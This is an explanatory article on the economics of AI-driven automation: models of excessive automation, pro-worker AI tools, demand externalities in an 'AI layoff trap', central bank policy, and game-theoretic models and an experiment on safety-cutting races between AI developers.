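The correction depends on machines being fairly expensive. In the example, the two gains are equal when the wage is one and a half times the cost of the machine. If the machine cost $5 instead of $20, automation would bring the larger gain until the wage fell to $7.50. In the full model, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, inventors automate every task.

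It also depends on new tasks going to people. The model assumes that they do at first, and that people are more productive at newer tasks. That has usually been true, but AGI as Barnett defined it in his essay on subsistence wages could also do any task invented later. Cheap labour would then give inventors no special reason to create new tasks.

Hémous and Olsen's rival model has no such balance. People again make new products at first, and firms automate more of them as low-skilled pay rises. Automation slows that growth in pay but doesn't stop it, so firms always have an incentive to automate. Eventually the automated share of products stabilises and everyone's wages rise. Low-skilled workers still have jobs, but their wages fall ever further behind those of high-skilled workers. A version of the model reproduces the course of the US skill premium, labour share and productivity from 1963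 to 2012.

Even a successful correction may leave workers with less than they had. In a policy brief, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say that the economy could settle at a lower labour share and perhaps lower employment. They add that automation could, at least in theory, squeeze labour more and more, "with disastrous consequences".

### What new occupations show

More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research cited in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Data science is a recent example. US statistical agencies first recognised it as an occupation in 2018, and by 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median pay of $113,000.

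New work also helps to explain why two centuries of automation didn't drive the labour share to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the US labour share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, even as factories and offices automated. The labour share is also higher in rich countries than in poor ones. In 2020 it was 60.5% of output in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa. This comparison is only suggestive, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

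The six-in-ten figure measures how much of today's work is new, not how much old work disappeared or whether the new jobs were better. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. "Warehouse picker" may count as a new occupation, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider it closer to an expansion of existing work, because almost anyone can learn it quickly, and the pay is low.

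New work doesn't always arrive in time for the people who need it, and it doesn't always suit them. British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages in general recovered only later, with help from railways, engineering and clerical work. Between 1940 and 1980, new American occupations were spread across the pay scale much as existing ones were. After 1980, automation mostly hit production and office jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required more education.

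Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate from industry data that over the previous three decades automation displaced labour faster than before, while new tasks created work for people more slowly. Labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, and in the economy as a whole from 58% to 52%.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues want more of what they call *pro-worker* AI, which makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. They argue that workers earn a premium for expertise only if it is both useful and scarce. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

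They divide technologies into five kinds according to their effect on expertise.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down |
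| Expertise-levelling | A finger clip that measures blood oxygen, so a technician can do what took a laboratory | Up for some, down for others | Up or down |
| Creating new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Up | Up |

A better tool may not help the person who uses it. Suppose an electrician installs 10 metres of cable an hour at $3 a metre and earns $30. A new tool lets her install 20 metres, but every other electrician buys one too, and competition cuts the price to $1.40. She now earns $28 an hour for installing twice as much cable. If lower prices had led customers to order a lot more cable, her pay might have gone up.

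Technology that creates new tasks is the only kind that Acemoglu and colleagues consider clearly good for workers. It adds work that needs people and raises demand for expertise that few people have yet. Because hardly anyone does this work already, newcomers have few existing workers to undercut.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need specialist training and a federal certificate, or supervision by someone who has one.

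- **The Automator** watches through a camera on a worker's hard hat and tells him what to do at each step. He needs only basic tool skills. The developers' long-term aim is to replace him with a robot, but his pay would fall even if the robot never came, because the airline no longer has to pay for expertise.
- **The Assistant** works with a trained mechanic. She uploads photographs and readings, and it suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases for her to learn from. She can take on harder faults, but so can her less experienced colleagues, which may hold down the pay of senior mechanics.
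- **Liftoff** trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and supports them on the job. Demand for this work is growing and few people can do it, so the mechanics gain a new skill without taking work from anyone.

All three would help an airline or a space company make repairs. A company choosing between them might care only about the cost of a repair, and the Automator could easily be the cheapest.

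### Is "pro-worker" well defined?

The economist Joshua Gans objects that parts of the definition conflict. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise can make it less valuable. When few people could read, those who could did very well. Universal education ended their advantage, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Gans also thinks it is very hard to predict which category a tool will fall into. An AI aid for teachers might make good teachers more effective, or it might let many more people teach.

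The Assistant is a tool that lets junior mechanics do senior work. It can raise or lower mechanics' total pay, depending on how much extra repair work customers want. Suppose an airline has 50 senior mechanics on $50 an hour and 50 juniors on $30, so its wage bill is $4,000 an hour. With the tool, everyone ends up on the same pay. If that pay is $42, mechanics as a group gain $200 an hour, although each senior loses $8. If it is $38, the group loses $200 an hour.

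Liftoff harms nobody in Acemoglu and colleagues' example because they assume that almost nobody maintains spacecraft yet. But they admit that today's trainees may be unhappy when a later version trains their competitors. Even the Automator would benefit some workers, because people in worse-paid jobs could become mechanics. Something similar happened when ride-hailing apps made it unnecessary to know a city's streets. The number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average.

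Calling a tool "pro-worker" is therefore more a forecast about the labour market than a description of the tool, and Gans is right that this makes it a poor label for deciding what to promote. It is easier to judge whether a tool keeps people necessary. The Automator's developers want to do without mechanics, while the Assistant and Liftoff are useless without them.

### Why the market might favour automation

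Gans thinks economists should start by asking what the market fails to price. Acemoglu and colleagues list such failures, but Gans finds the list hard to connect to their policies. They concede that there may be simpler explanations for why companies don't build more pro-worker AI. It might be less profitable or not feasible, or companies might see no point in building it if they expect AGI within a few years. But Acemoglu and colleagues think bad incentives are a large part of the explanation.

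**Managers want to depend less on workers.** A company in conflict with its union may automate to strengthen its position, even if another tool would produce more. Managers also have a reason to automate where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. If an airline pays a mechanic $30 an hour and a machine can do his work for $20, the airline saves $10 by replacing him. But if the most he could produce in another job is worth $15 an hour, society spends $20 on machinery to free $15 of labour, so total output falls even though the airline gains. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn such a premium.

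**Pro-worker tools may not exist yet.** Developers who believe their customers care only about cutting costs will build products that cut costs. Employers then find few pro-worker tools for sale, and those are often immature. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to fix this eventually if the opportunities are real.

**Developers build on what they already sell.** Leading AI companies know how to make automation software and sell it to large businesses, and other products might compete with their own. Start-ups that depend on these companies as platforms or customers face the same pressure. Hémous and Olsen describe a similar trap in energy. When most electricity came from fossil fuels, a better part for a power station had a far larger market than a better part for a solar panel, so inventors kept improving fossil-fuel technology.

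**Some workers resist new tools.** Learning to use the Assistant takes effort and basic skills. If mechanics can't or won't learn, the airline has less reason to buy it.

**AI researchers want to build AGI.** Acemoglu and colleagues argue that researchers in the field have long treated building machines that outthink people as their highest goal. That could lead them to neglect useful, even profitable, tools that need a person.

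US taxes also encourage companies to replace workers. Acemoglu (2021) reports in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* that labour had faced an effective tax rate of more than 25% for forty years, while the rate on software and equipment had fallen from about 15% to below 5% in many cases. Suppose a company can do a task for $100 in wages or $110 in machinery before tax. A 25% tax on the wages and a 5% tax on the machinery raise those costs to $125 and $115.50, so the company automates even though the machine uses more resources.

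The argument is plausible, but its authors have little direct evidence of how large the problem is. They say no authoritative estimates exist and call their own view of what firms are adopting an informal assessment. Several of the failures would shrink as the market matured. The incentive to escape high wages and the tax gap are the most likely causes of a lasting bias, since neither depends on companies overlooking a profitable product. Firms can also reduce one another's sales by automating, which is a separate reason for excessive automation.

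### Tools that need a person

Some people think even a perfectly working market would favor automating work over assisting workers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue this on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare giving a cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that cleans rooms on its own.

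A cleaner who has to spend at least five minutes in each hotel room can't clean more than 12 rooms an hour, however good her equipment becomes. To clean 1,000 rooms an hour, a hotel chain would need at least 84 cleaners. But a factory can make 1,000 robots to clean 1,000 rooms at the same time, and then make 1,000 more. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job, so they expect autonomous machines to replace technology that assists workers as AI improves.

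This explains why a robot that could do the whole job would be so valuable, but it doesn't show that the robot would be cheaper than a worker. Robots need materials, energy and computing power, and in Restrepo's model people keep some jobs because replacing them would take computing power that is worth more elsewhere. But mass production usually lowers the cost of machines, and cheap machines are one condition under which Acemoglu and Restrepo's correction fails.

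Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will more often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because its mistakes matter less in that role. A robotic surgeon has to be right almost every time, whereas a stethoscope only has to improve a doctor's diagnosis. An AI agent that still fails most freelance projects can't replace a freelancer, but it might save her hours of work. This advantage will probably last only while AI is unreliable, and AI is improving quickly.

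### Would threatened workers pay for better tools?

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that workers whose jobs are threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and he expects this "countermarket" to be very large. Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year and could earn only $35,000 in another job. She should be willing to pay up to $15,000 a year for software that lets her keep her current job. A hundred thousand people like her could spend up to $1.5 billion a year.

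Drago also thinks products in this market could improve faster, because there are more individual workers than companies, and large companies are slow to buy and give feedback. More customers also give producers more experience and lower their costs, as happened with solar panels. His company, Workshop Labs, is building AI models that learn one person's knowledge and values and work only for that person. He therefore has a commercial interest in this argument, just as Mechanize has in the opposite one.

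In terms of directed technical change, Drago is relying on market size. He recognises that the market could shrink, because people who have lost their income can't buy tools. He therefore wants developers to start while ordinary people still have money to spend.

Another difficulty is that the translator's software is worth buying only if she and the software together outperform the best machine working alone. Once the machine matches them, an employer has no reason to pay for her time. Drago's partial answer is that an AI trained on a worker's own local knowledge might do some tasks better than a general model, and that the worker would earn the income because she controlled that AI. But then she would be living off something she owned, and the work itself might no longer require her.

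### How benchmarks steer research

The way researchers measure progress also affects what they build. They usually count a problem as solved when an AI system working alone does better than people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this convention steers AI towards replacing people. A laboratory that wants the top score has no reason to teach its model to ask good questions, admit uncertainty or help its user learn, because these skills earn no points.

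The AI that performs best alone may not be the best at assisting a person. In a hypothetical example, one AI reads 90% of medical scans correctly, but its errors are so unpredictable that a doctor can't tell when to overrule it. Another reads only 85% correctly, but the 15% it gets wrong are exactly the blurry scans. If the doctor reads those herself and gets 90% of them right, the pair gets 98.5% right overall. An ordinary benchmark would still rank the first AI higher. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, who found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team worse.

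Kulveit and colleagues propose to test people and AI together, starting with real software problems. Some programmers would work alone, others would work with AI, either live or by handing work back and forth, and an AI would also work alone. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how long they took. They would also check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, and whether they programmed better than before once the AI was taken away. Such tests are slow and expensive, and results vary with the people who take part, so Kulveit and colleagues would keep cheap tests of AI alone for early screening and save the trials with people for systems close to release.

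The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a similar argument in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", named after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson warned that workers lose their bargaining power when machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, but keep some when machines do what people can't. In 2025 he and Andreas Haupt proposed "centaur evaluations", which also score people and AI as a team.

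Benchmarks plausibly influence researchers, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how much. Companies might pursue automation just as hard under different benchmarks if their customers paid for it. Customers also find uses that the benchmarks don't reward. In usage reports that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Anthropic classified 52% of tasks as augmenting people in early 2026, up from 47% in 2025.

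## Why might firms automate more than is good for them?

Firms might automate too much because a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, while other firms lose most of what that worker used to spend. If every firm automates for this reason, they can all end up with lower profits than if they had all held back. The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on where workers would have spent the lost wages and on how governments and central banks respond.

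### Who pays for a lost customer?

Workers are also customers. When a car factory lays off a welder, she eats out less and puts off replacing her fridge. The factory saves her wage and loses hardly any sales, because she spent most of her money at other businesses. The sales those businesses lose are a *demand externality*.

Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University published a model of this in March 2026, in a paper called *The AI Layoff Trap*. The model has four main ingredients:

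- **The cost saving, s**, is the wage for a task minus the cost of having AI do it, so s = w − c.
- **The demand loss, ℓ**, is the spending that all the firms together lose when AI takes over one worker's task. If workers spend a share λ of their income on these firms' products, and new jobs or benefits replace a share η of the lost income, then ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.
- **The integration friction, k**, measures how hard it is to fit AI into the business. A firm automates its easiest tasks first, and once it has automated a share α of them, the next one costs an extra kα.
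- **The number of firms, N**, determines how widely the lost sales are spread. All the firms are the same size and sell the same product.

Because the firms divide their customers' spending equally, each loses ℓ/N in sales when spending falls by ℓ. A firm that automates one more task therefore gains s, loses ℓ/N and pays kα. It stops when the gain no longer covers the costs:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole demand loss and stop earlier:

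α = (s − ℓ) / k

Rivals' choices don't appear in the first formula because their layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Automating up to the level the formula gives is therefore a dominant strategy, the firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. Better forecasts wouldn't help, since the firms in the model already foresee everything that will happen. Tsoukalas says in Business Wire's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap” That Harms Both Workers* that each firm feels only "a tiny pinch" from the lost demand.

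### An example with five firms

Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI can do it for 0.3, which saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and 30% of lost income is replaced. Automating the task then reduces demand by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, where 0.7 is the share of lost income that isn't replaced. With five firms, the one that automates loses 0.07 of this and its four rivals lose the other 0.28. The friction is 1.

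The table shows the results for a firm with 100 tasks. Profits and incomes are in units of one task's wage, and workers earn 100 before any automation.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or any number deciding together | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Five | 63% | +2.2 | 55.9 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

A monopolist loses all the sales that its own layoffs destroy, so it stops automating at the point where its profits are highest. When very many firms compete, each ignores almost all of the demand its layoffs destroy. These firms replace 70% of their workers' tasks and earn no more than they did at the start.

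If the five firms all agreed to stop automating at 35%, each would gain 6.1. A firm that broke the agreement and went to 63% would gain 10.0. If the other four were already at 63%, a firm that stayed at 35% would end up 1.7 worse off than before anyone automated, while a firm that joined them would end up 2.2 better off. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and they support the premise that firms lose out to competitors if they limit their automation.

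The model explains how excessive automation could reduce the incomes of both firms and workers, which could happen in an economy that still needed most of its workers. It doesn't show that people become unnecessary. Even with very many firms, people do 30% of the tasks, and the firms would automate only 35% if they could coordinate. The model also covers only one period, so it can't predict whether laid-off workers stay out of work.

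### What if replacing workers were easy?

Without friction, firms automate either everything or nothing. Suppose five firms have 100 tasks each, and a task costs 1 when a worker does it and 0.8 when AI does. Automating a task saves a firm 0.2 and reduces the five firms' combined sales by 0.35. Only 0.07 of that loss falls on the firm that automates, so all five automate everything. Each firm then saves 20 but loses 35 in sales, which leaves it 15 worse off than if none had automated.

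But if AI costs 0.3, the saving of 0.7 is larger than the whole demand loss. Full automation then raises the firms' joint profits, so they are not in a trap, even though every worker has lost her job. Firms can also be in the trap while they still employ many people, so the trap is a poor guide to whether firms will need people.

AI can improve by becoming cheaper or by producing more. In the example with friction, if the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.2, five firms automate 73% of tasks and their joint optimum rises to 45%, which leaves the gap at 28 percentage points. AI that produces more than a person widens the gap, because a firm that adopts it can also take customers from its rivals. If AI produced 10% more per task, and each task initially brought in 1.2 in sales, the five firms would automate about 70% of tasks. Their joint optimum would stay at 35%, because they can't all take customers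 from each other.

### Which policies would change a firm's decision?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge a policy by whether it closes the gap between what firms do and what would maximize their combined profits. The table applies their formulas to the five firms.

| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
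| Retraining that doubles replaced income to 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 58% | 35% |
| A deal between four of the five firms | 42% for members, 63% for the other | 35% |
| A tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises a firm's profits by giving customers more money to spend, but automating another task still saves the firm 0.7 and loses it 0.07 in sales, so its decision stays the same. This result applies to payments that everyone receives, employed or not. Payments only to people who lose their jobs would replace some of the lost spending and narrow the gap.

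A tax on profits doesn't stop firms from automating too much. If the government takes 30% of a firm's profits, the level of automation that makes the most profit before tax still makes the most after tax.

Retraining helps because workers who find new jobs keep spending. Firms then automate slightly more, but the amount of automation that is best for them also rises. If laid-off workers moved quickly into better-paid jobs, the externality would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, and cite a 1993 finding by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan that displaced workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. This is good evidence about what happens to these workers, but weaker evidence about total spending, which also depends on what other people earn from the new technology.

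Voluntary deals to limit automation fail because each firm can earn more by breaking them. The threat of retaliation does little to prevent this, because firms can't see how much work a rival has automated. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so a firm that discovers it has been cheated can't restore the old arrangement.

The tax works because 0.28 equals the loss that a firm would otherwise impose on its rivals. But firms might still oppose it. Each would get the full gain of 6.1 if the government returned the revenue to them in equal payments, but would end up 3.7 worse off than before any automation if none of the money came back, even though the amount of automation was ideal. Business Wire notes that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad.

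Falling wages don't close the gap either, although cheaper labour makes automation less attractive in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If the wage in this example fell to 0.6, five firms would automate only about 26% of tasks, but automating 9% would be best for them as a group. The remaining workers would also have less to spend.

### Where does the money go?

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on products from the sector that employs them, which is far too high for most industries. Workers at a furniture factory might spend 2% of their pay on furniture, and if the factory exports most of what it makes, layoffs barely affect demand for its products. If workers spent 5% of their income in the sector, five firms would automate about 69% of tasks, when about 67% would be best for them jointly.

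The lost spending would still hurt other industries, because laid-off furniture workers would buy fewer meals and haircuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore think a model with many industries would show a larger problem. This is plausible, but it means that an agreement within one industry would do little good, because most of the damage would be in others.

Spending by owners can replace some of the sales that firms lose when they automate jobs. If owners spent half their profits on the firms' products, the five firms in the example would automate about 58% of tasks instead of 63%. The excess automation would disappear only if owners spent all their profits on those products. But money that owners spend on other products supports sales in other industries, and money they save can pay for new factories or data centres. AI suppliers spend their income too. A model of one sector can't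 show how much of this spending replaces what workers would have bought.

Falling prices complicate the claim that everyone loses. In the basic model, AI produces as much as the workers it replaces, so when customers spend less, prices fall but output doesn't, and anyone who still has money can buy more with it. When five firms automate 63% of tasks, spending falls by 0.22 per task. If the firms were at least covering wages beforehand, prices fall by at most 22%, while workers' total income falls by 44%. Workers still lose as a group, but part of the firms' loss is a gain for their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure gains and losses in money, and acknowledge that this understates what people gain when more productive AI makes goods cheaper.

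### Could the whole economy shrink?

If owners had everything they wanted and saw nothing worth investing in, lost wages could shrink the economy even as technology improved. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items although its machines could produce 10,000.

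Imas then tries a more realistic economy with an output of 100, where workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and prices by 30%. Because people already have most of what they want, the lower prices raise spending that doesn't depend on income by only a little, from 38 to 40, and output falls by almost 48%. To prevent the fall, spending that doesn't depend on income would have to double to about 76.

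If it rose by half, to 57, the labour share could drop to about 33% before output shrank. The result depends heavily on whether people find new things to buy. Imas points out that earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games, and that wealthy owners might spend heavily on AI companions or longer lives. He also expects governments to act before output falls. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably wouldn't make it negative, though workers could suffer badly even in a growing economy.

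Citrini Research described a more dramatic version of this idea, a possible future in which layoffs reduce spending, firms respond by automating more, and unemployment passes 10%. Investors and economists attacked it in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said the scenario violated basic accounting, because AI either raises production, income and spending or fails to deliver. But people don't have to spend all their income, which is why the island's machines stand idle.

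Other critics had a stronger point. Salman Ahmed of Fidelity International expected politicians to protect displaced workers, and he expected energy needs to slow adoption. Citadel Securities, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), argued that a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no government spending in response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in compute.

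It would be surprising if all of those conditions held, but these critics were answering Citrini, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume much less. In their model, firms automate too much whenever several compete and laid-off workers' spending is not fully replaced, even without a spiral or recession. In that case, the effect might be too small to notice. Its clearest sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that detecting it would take more job losses than had happened when they wrote. Business Wire calls the result a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis.

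### What a central bank could do

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) puts the demand externality into a model of a whole economy with investment and a central bank. In the model, workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income. In the main simulation, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more.

If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output falls by about 7%. Workers also get a smaller share of that output, so their consumption ends up about 12% lower. If the bank instead adjusts the rate to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10%. Workers consume less at first but eventually consume about 4.5% more than before. The difference comes entirely from policy, since the technology is the same in both cases.

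When AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer workers, so pay has to fall relative to prices for everyone to find a job. Employers rarely cut pay directly, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank has to tolerate some inflation to maintain full employment. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily deliver. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour as well. They don't predict a slump, and they leave out the chance that AI speeds up invention, which could encourage owners to spend and invest more.

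Policies other than an automation tax could also help. A central bank that keeps people employed replaces part of the income they would have lost, which narrows the gap in the Layoff Trap model between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them. An employment subsidy changes the firm's decision directly. With five firms, paying 0.28 for every task that a person does would reduce the saving from automation just as much as taxing every automated task by 0.28. The government would have to fund the subsidy, but it wouldn't have to measure how much work AI does.

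### Workers who can't wait

Automation can be too fast even when total demand is healthy. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies workers who need time to move to new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

Suppose automation costs a worker $30,000 this year, but a more productive economy will pay her an extra $33,000 next year. If she could borrow $30,000 at 5% interest, she would repay $31,500 and have $1,500 left. If no bank will lend to her, she may have to sell her car or leave her flat before the extra money arrives. A firm that can borrow at 5% considers only that the later gain is larger than the earlier loss.

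Beraja and Zorzi find that firms automate too much because they ignore how badly workers need income early in the transition. In their model, even a government that didn't care about inequality would have reason to slow automation, because doing so makes the economy more efficient. With realistic numbers, the best policy raises welfare by 4%, and slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous.

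The argument holds even if firms lose no customers, and it applies to a monopolist as well as to firms in a crowded market. The harm falls on displaced workers, so firms would have no reason to slow down even if they could all agree to do so. Timing is also a problem, because a worker who finds a good job after three years may be better off in the end but still has to pay the rent until then.

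## Why do AI developers and states race?

AI developers and states race because the first to build a very powerful AI could win an enormous prize, while everyone shares the damage if it goes wrong. A developer that slows down gives up much of its chance at the prize but removes only part of the danger. How hard rivals race depends largely on how much better it is to come first than second, and researchers disagree about the size of that advantage.

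Racing affects whether people stay necessary because it makes developers and governments feel less able to refuse technology that replaces people. An AI lab might prefer to build tools for aircraft mechanics, and a general might prefer to keep officers in charge of weapons. But both may act against those preferences if a rival is about to pull ahead with machines that need neither mechanics nor officers.

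### Teams that cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four ingredients:

- **Capability, c**, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety, s**, runs from 0, for no precautions at all, to 1, for total safety.
- **The score**, c − s, decides the race. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
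- **Enmity, e**, is how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team could be unsure of its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, research groups know their own money and skills but not how hard the problem is.

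Suppose both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning goes up by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, because the winner's AI has an 80% chance of working, so the expected gain is 0.008. The team wins half the time, and when it does, the cut adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from cutting safety, and its rival can make the same calculation. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%.

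Both teams lose from this. With full precautions, each would have had an even chance of a successful AI. After the race to cut corners, each has a 25% chance. The general formula for n teams is

s = µ / (e × n)

unless that comes to more than 1, in which case every team takes full precautions.

### What raises the danger

The table applies the formulas from the paper to several cases in which µ is 1. It gives the chance of disaster.

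| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. A team with four equal rivals wins one time in five, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, because losing to a careful rival is then less bad.

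Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, but it has to skip enough precautions to stay ahead of the next team. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes almost no precautions, and its AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

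The results also depend on how much a team gains by skimping on precautions. When µ is large, that gain is small compared with the differences in capability between teams. If µ were 2 in the first example, both teams would take full precautions. Adding teams can even reduce the risk when µ is large. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

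### How fast three laboratories would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how fast to go, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how careful to be. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into stronger AI. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, but only one wins the commercial prize, most likely one that finishes early.

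Three laboratories deciding together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. A laboratory racing the other two would require a reduction of 8.3%. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that, and another 0.5 points arise because the laboratory ignores the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals. The other 7.5 points come from competition for the prize.

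| | Computing power spent on stronger AI | Time to reach AI that beats top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, but speed matters half as much for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

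The 18 months begin when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. He took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until three laboratories would choose to devote half their computing power to stronger AI. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this hard, but it can't show that real ones do. If the starting risk were 25%, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. If it were below about 12%, no strength of contest would make the laboratories devote exactly half their computing power to stronger AI.

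The model is more useful for judging what happens to a laboratory that holds back alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the cautious laboratory's own chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, which few boards of directors would accept.

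### Do people race like this?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play a simplified AI race for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, each of whom played a company competing against one other.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more at once, whatever the rival did:

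| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Winners then risked losing everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and each winner's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

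Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later.

The maximum risk may have made so little difference because the rules let a player win without coming near it. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, she wins outright and has about 110 units, with only a 10% chance of losing them even in the 90% group.

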